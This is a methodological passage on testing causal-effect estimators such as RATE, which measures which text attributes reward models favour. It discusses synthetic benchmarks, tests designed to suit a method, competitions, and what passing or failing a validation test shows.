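In *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, Yu and Sun (2025) tested 16 modern estimators under a wider range of conditions, using 43,200 datasets. 62% of the estimates had a larger mean squared error than assuming no effect for anyone. That figure doesn't carry over to RATE, because the study estimated effects for particular kinds of case, which are harder to estimate than the averages RATE targets. But the same comparison applies, so any test of RATE with nonzero effects should report how much better RATE does than an estimator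 that always returns zero.

If the score is a plain sum, the experimenter can use the leakage measured in the test to calculate how large a weight would have to be to overturn a result, without guessing the real model's weights. Suppose the estimate for length is 0.30, every rewrite has the intended length, and the only leakage is 0.1 into formality. For the true effect of length to be zero, the reward model would have to give 3 points for formality, ten times the estimated effect of length. If other evidence puts the weight of formality at about 0.5, the true effect of length is about 0.25. This calculation can't account for interactions or unmeasured attributes.

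It is also hard to predict what happens when a method's assumptions fail. Poinsot and colleagues tested CausalNF, a neural network that estimates counterfactuals and requires smooth, reversible equations. Replacing some of the equations with ones that violated this requirement did not significantly increase its errors. They then gave it data that could have come from either of two sets of equations, which produce the same observations but different counterfactuals. CausalNF always settled on the same set, so its errors were large whenever the other set was the true one. RATE has a similar problem when polish depends on the direction of the rewrite.

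### Fitting the test to the application

Some researchers try to narrow the gap by building each test from the data they want to analyse. *Synth-Validation* (2017) fixes the average effect at a chosen value and fits the rest of a generating model to the observed data. It repeats this for several values, then compares estimators on the resulting datasets to choose one for the real data.

Parikh, Varjao and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Causal Inference Methods*, give the user more control. Their system, Credence, trains neural networks to minimise, in simplified form,

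$$\text{distance}(\text{real}, \text{generated}) + \alpha\,\lvert\text{effect} - f\rvert + \beta\,\lvert\text{hidden confounding} - g\rvert.$$

A user of Credence chooses the effect $f$, the amount of hidden confounding $g$, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which determine how strictly the networks must match $f$ and $g$. Parikh and colleagues tested Credence in simulations where they knew the true process, and found that it could reproduce the correct ranking of estimators from a single sample.

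A dataset from a randomized employment programme motivates this approach. Four common estimators gave effects on income of 371, 819, 886 and 1,079. The disagreement is less serious than it looks, since the lowest estimate has a standard deviation of 395. But a researcher who had to report one figure would want to know which method to trust on data like these.

A close fit between the synthetic and observed data doesn't show that an estimator will work on the real reward model. The user can't learn the true effect or the hidden confounding from the observed data and has to choose them, and those choices largely determine which estimators do well. Curth and colleagues add that such tests probably favour estimators that resemble the generating model.

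Gentzel and colleagues found direct evidence that algorithms can rank differently on real data than on synthetic data from a model fitted to it. They worked with three software systems, including the database Postgres, where they could run the same query under different settings and observe every outcome. They learned causal models from these results, used the models to generate synthetic data, and tested three algorithms on both the real and the synthetic data. Some of the rankings agreed for one system, but the rankings for Postgres differed significantly. The rankings on synthetic data also depended on which algorithm had learned the model that generated it.

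For a reward model, the equivalent of *Synth-Validation* would be to fix the target attribute's weight and fit the other weights to the model's scores for real responses. The software experiments suggest not relying on that test alone. A researcher can also have a program write exact pairs for attributes such as triple spaces and score them with the reward model under study. If RATE fails on these easy attributes, there is little reason to trust its estimates for tone or helpfulness on the same model.

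### Nobody chose the test to suit the estimator

Reber and colleagues designed both RATE and its tests. In the typo experiment, GPT-4o makes the same error whichever way it changes the opening letter, and a second rewrite cancels errors of this kind. They could just as easily have chosen an off-target attribute that GPT-4o adds in one direction and removes in the other, and RATE would have failed. It is reasonable to demonstrate a method on the problem it was meant to solve, but the success is stronger evidence about typos than about rewriting errors in general.

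Some tests combine real texts with simulated outcomes, so researchers have to choose which property of the texts will influence the outcome. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, warn that researchers may unintentionally pick a property they know their method will recover. Keith and colleagues propose a competition in which one group builds the dataset and other groups estimate the effect without knowing how the data were made.

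Gentzel and colleagues surveyed 91 papers. Of these, 74 used synthetic data, and 30 of those used nothing else. Only six papers compared an algorithm's predictions with the effects of interventions in a real system. Gentzel and colleagues would keep using synthetic data, but they regard conclusions that rest on it alone as exploratory.

A competition removes the temptation to favour one's own method, but its dataset can still favour a method by accident. Keith and colleagues take as their model the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Competition, whose organisers created 77 kinds of simulated outcome for real data on 4,802 people. In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) were surprised to find that random forests beat neural networks on some of these outcomes. The organisers had reduced 27 count variables to two values each before calculating the outcomes, but gave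 contestants the original counts. This suited the forests, because a decision tree splits a variable at a threshold anyway. When Curth and van der Schaar supplied the two-valued versions, the neural networks improved substantially and the forests' performance did not change.

Poinsot and colleagues accept that every synthetic test favours some methods, and argue that the harm comes from not knowing which. They want researchers to publish the set of causal models they considered, the questions they asked about those models, the training data, the procedure that generated the examples, and how often it produces each kind. They also advise starting with a simple case and adding one complication at a time, to show which one causes a failure. These are good rules for a test of RATE. An experimenter could begin with a clean sum, then add typos, an interaction and a rewriter whose errors depend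 on direction, and report the bias after each step. Even then, as Poinsot and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can simulate an influence they haven't thought of.

A competition for reward models would need an extra rule to limit scoring, such as one batch of texts per contestant. Otherwise, contestants might work out a simple hand-written formula by adding one word at a time, which would be much harder with a real reward model.

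### Checks that do not need a known effect

Reber and colleagues compared ArmoRM's scores for HH-RLHF responses before and after GPT-4o rewrote their sentiment twice. The distribution of scores did not return to the original, so GPT-4o had changed more than sentiment. This is a good reason not to trust the single-rewrite estimator on these data, but it doesn't show whether RATE is right, because the shift could come from errors that cancel.

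The absence of a shift would not have been proof either. The earlier reward gives 2 points for the attribute and half a point for polish. If every original response with the attribute is polished and no other response is, a rewriter trained on similar texts may have learned to add and remove the two together. In that case, every text returns to its original score after two rewrites, so the check does not reveal the error, even though RATE and the naive estimator both give 2.5 and the true effect is 2.

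Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy checked the pairs of texts in three ways. They made their final measurements with three rewriters, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and the reward differences for the same responses were positively correlated between any two rewriters. GPT-5-mini also graded how well each pair isolated the attribute, and gave the vast majority a 9 or 10 out of 10. Finally, they showed pairs to a language model without naming the attribute and asked it what had changed. In most cases, its answer had essentially the same meaning as the real attribute.

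These results suggest that the rewriters mostly changed the target attribute, since a rewriter that mostly changed something else would have done badly on the guessing task. But if one response ends with "Hope this helps!", a reader will name that difference even if the rewriter also smoothed a few sentences, and the reward model may respond to both. The correlation also doesn't rule out an unwanted change that all three rewriters make. Of the 17 candidate biases that reached the final stage, ten held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. This supports the direction of those ten effects more than their exact size.

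Interactions are easier to check. RATE's estimates apply to texts in the rewriter's style. To test whether typos change the effect, a researcher can have a program add the same typos to both texts in each pair of rewrites and score them again. With the earlier reward of $2W - 3T - WT$, the average difference would fall from 2 points to 1, showing that typos reduce the effect. Weighting the two differences by how common typos are in the original texts would then give the correct ATE of 1.7. The same approach works for any off-target attribute that a program can add to both texts, but not for tone or style.

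Agreement with expectations is the weakest check. Parikh and colleagues point out that an expert's intuition may contradict an accurate estimate or agree with a biased one. A small estimated effect of length in NCSOFT's model would seem plausible because the company tried to reduce that effect, but it would seem just as plausible if RATE had underestimated the effect.

### Why failure counts for more than success

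Suppose that half of candidate estimators are reliable and that reliable ones pass a test 95% of the time. Unreliable ones pass it half the time, because the test leaves out many of the conditions in which they go wrong. A pass then raises the probability that an estimator is reliable from 50% to 66%, while a failure lowers it to 9%. If the test suits the method so well that 90% of unreliable estimators pass, a pass raises the probability to only 51%.

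A failure is strong evidence against an estimator only if the test is fair. The known effect has to be correct, the estimator has to be designed to estimate that same quantity, and the test conditions have to be ones that could occur in a real reward model. For example, a failure caused by a strong interaction with typos matters little for a dataset that contains no typos.

The naive estimator failed a fair test under fairly ordinary conditions. Real datasets contain correlations like those in the tests, so its large estimated effects for length, complexity and helpfulness are poor evidence of what a reward model rewards. RATE passed the same tests, so its estimates are better evidence when the main risk is an error that GPT-4o makes in both directions of rewriting.
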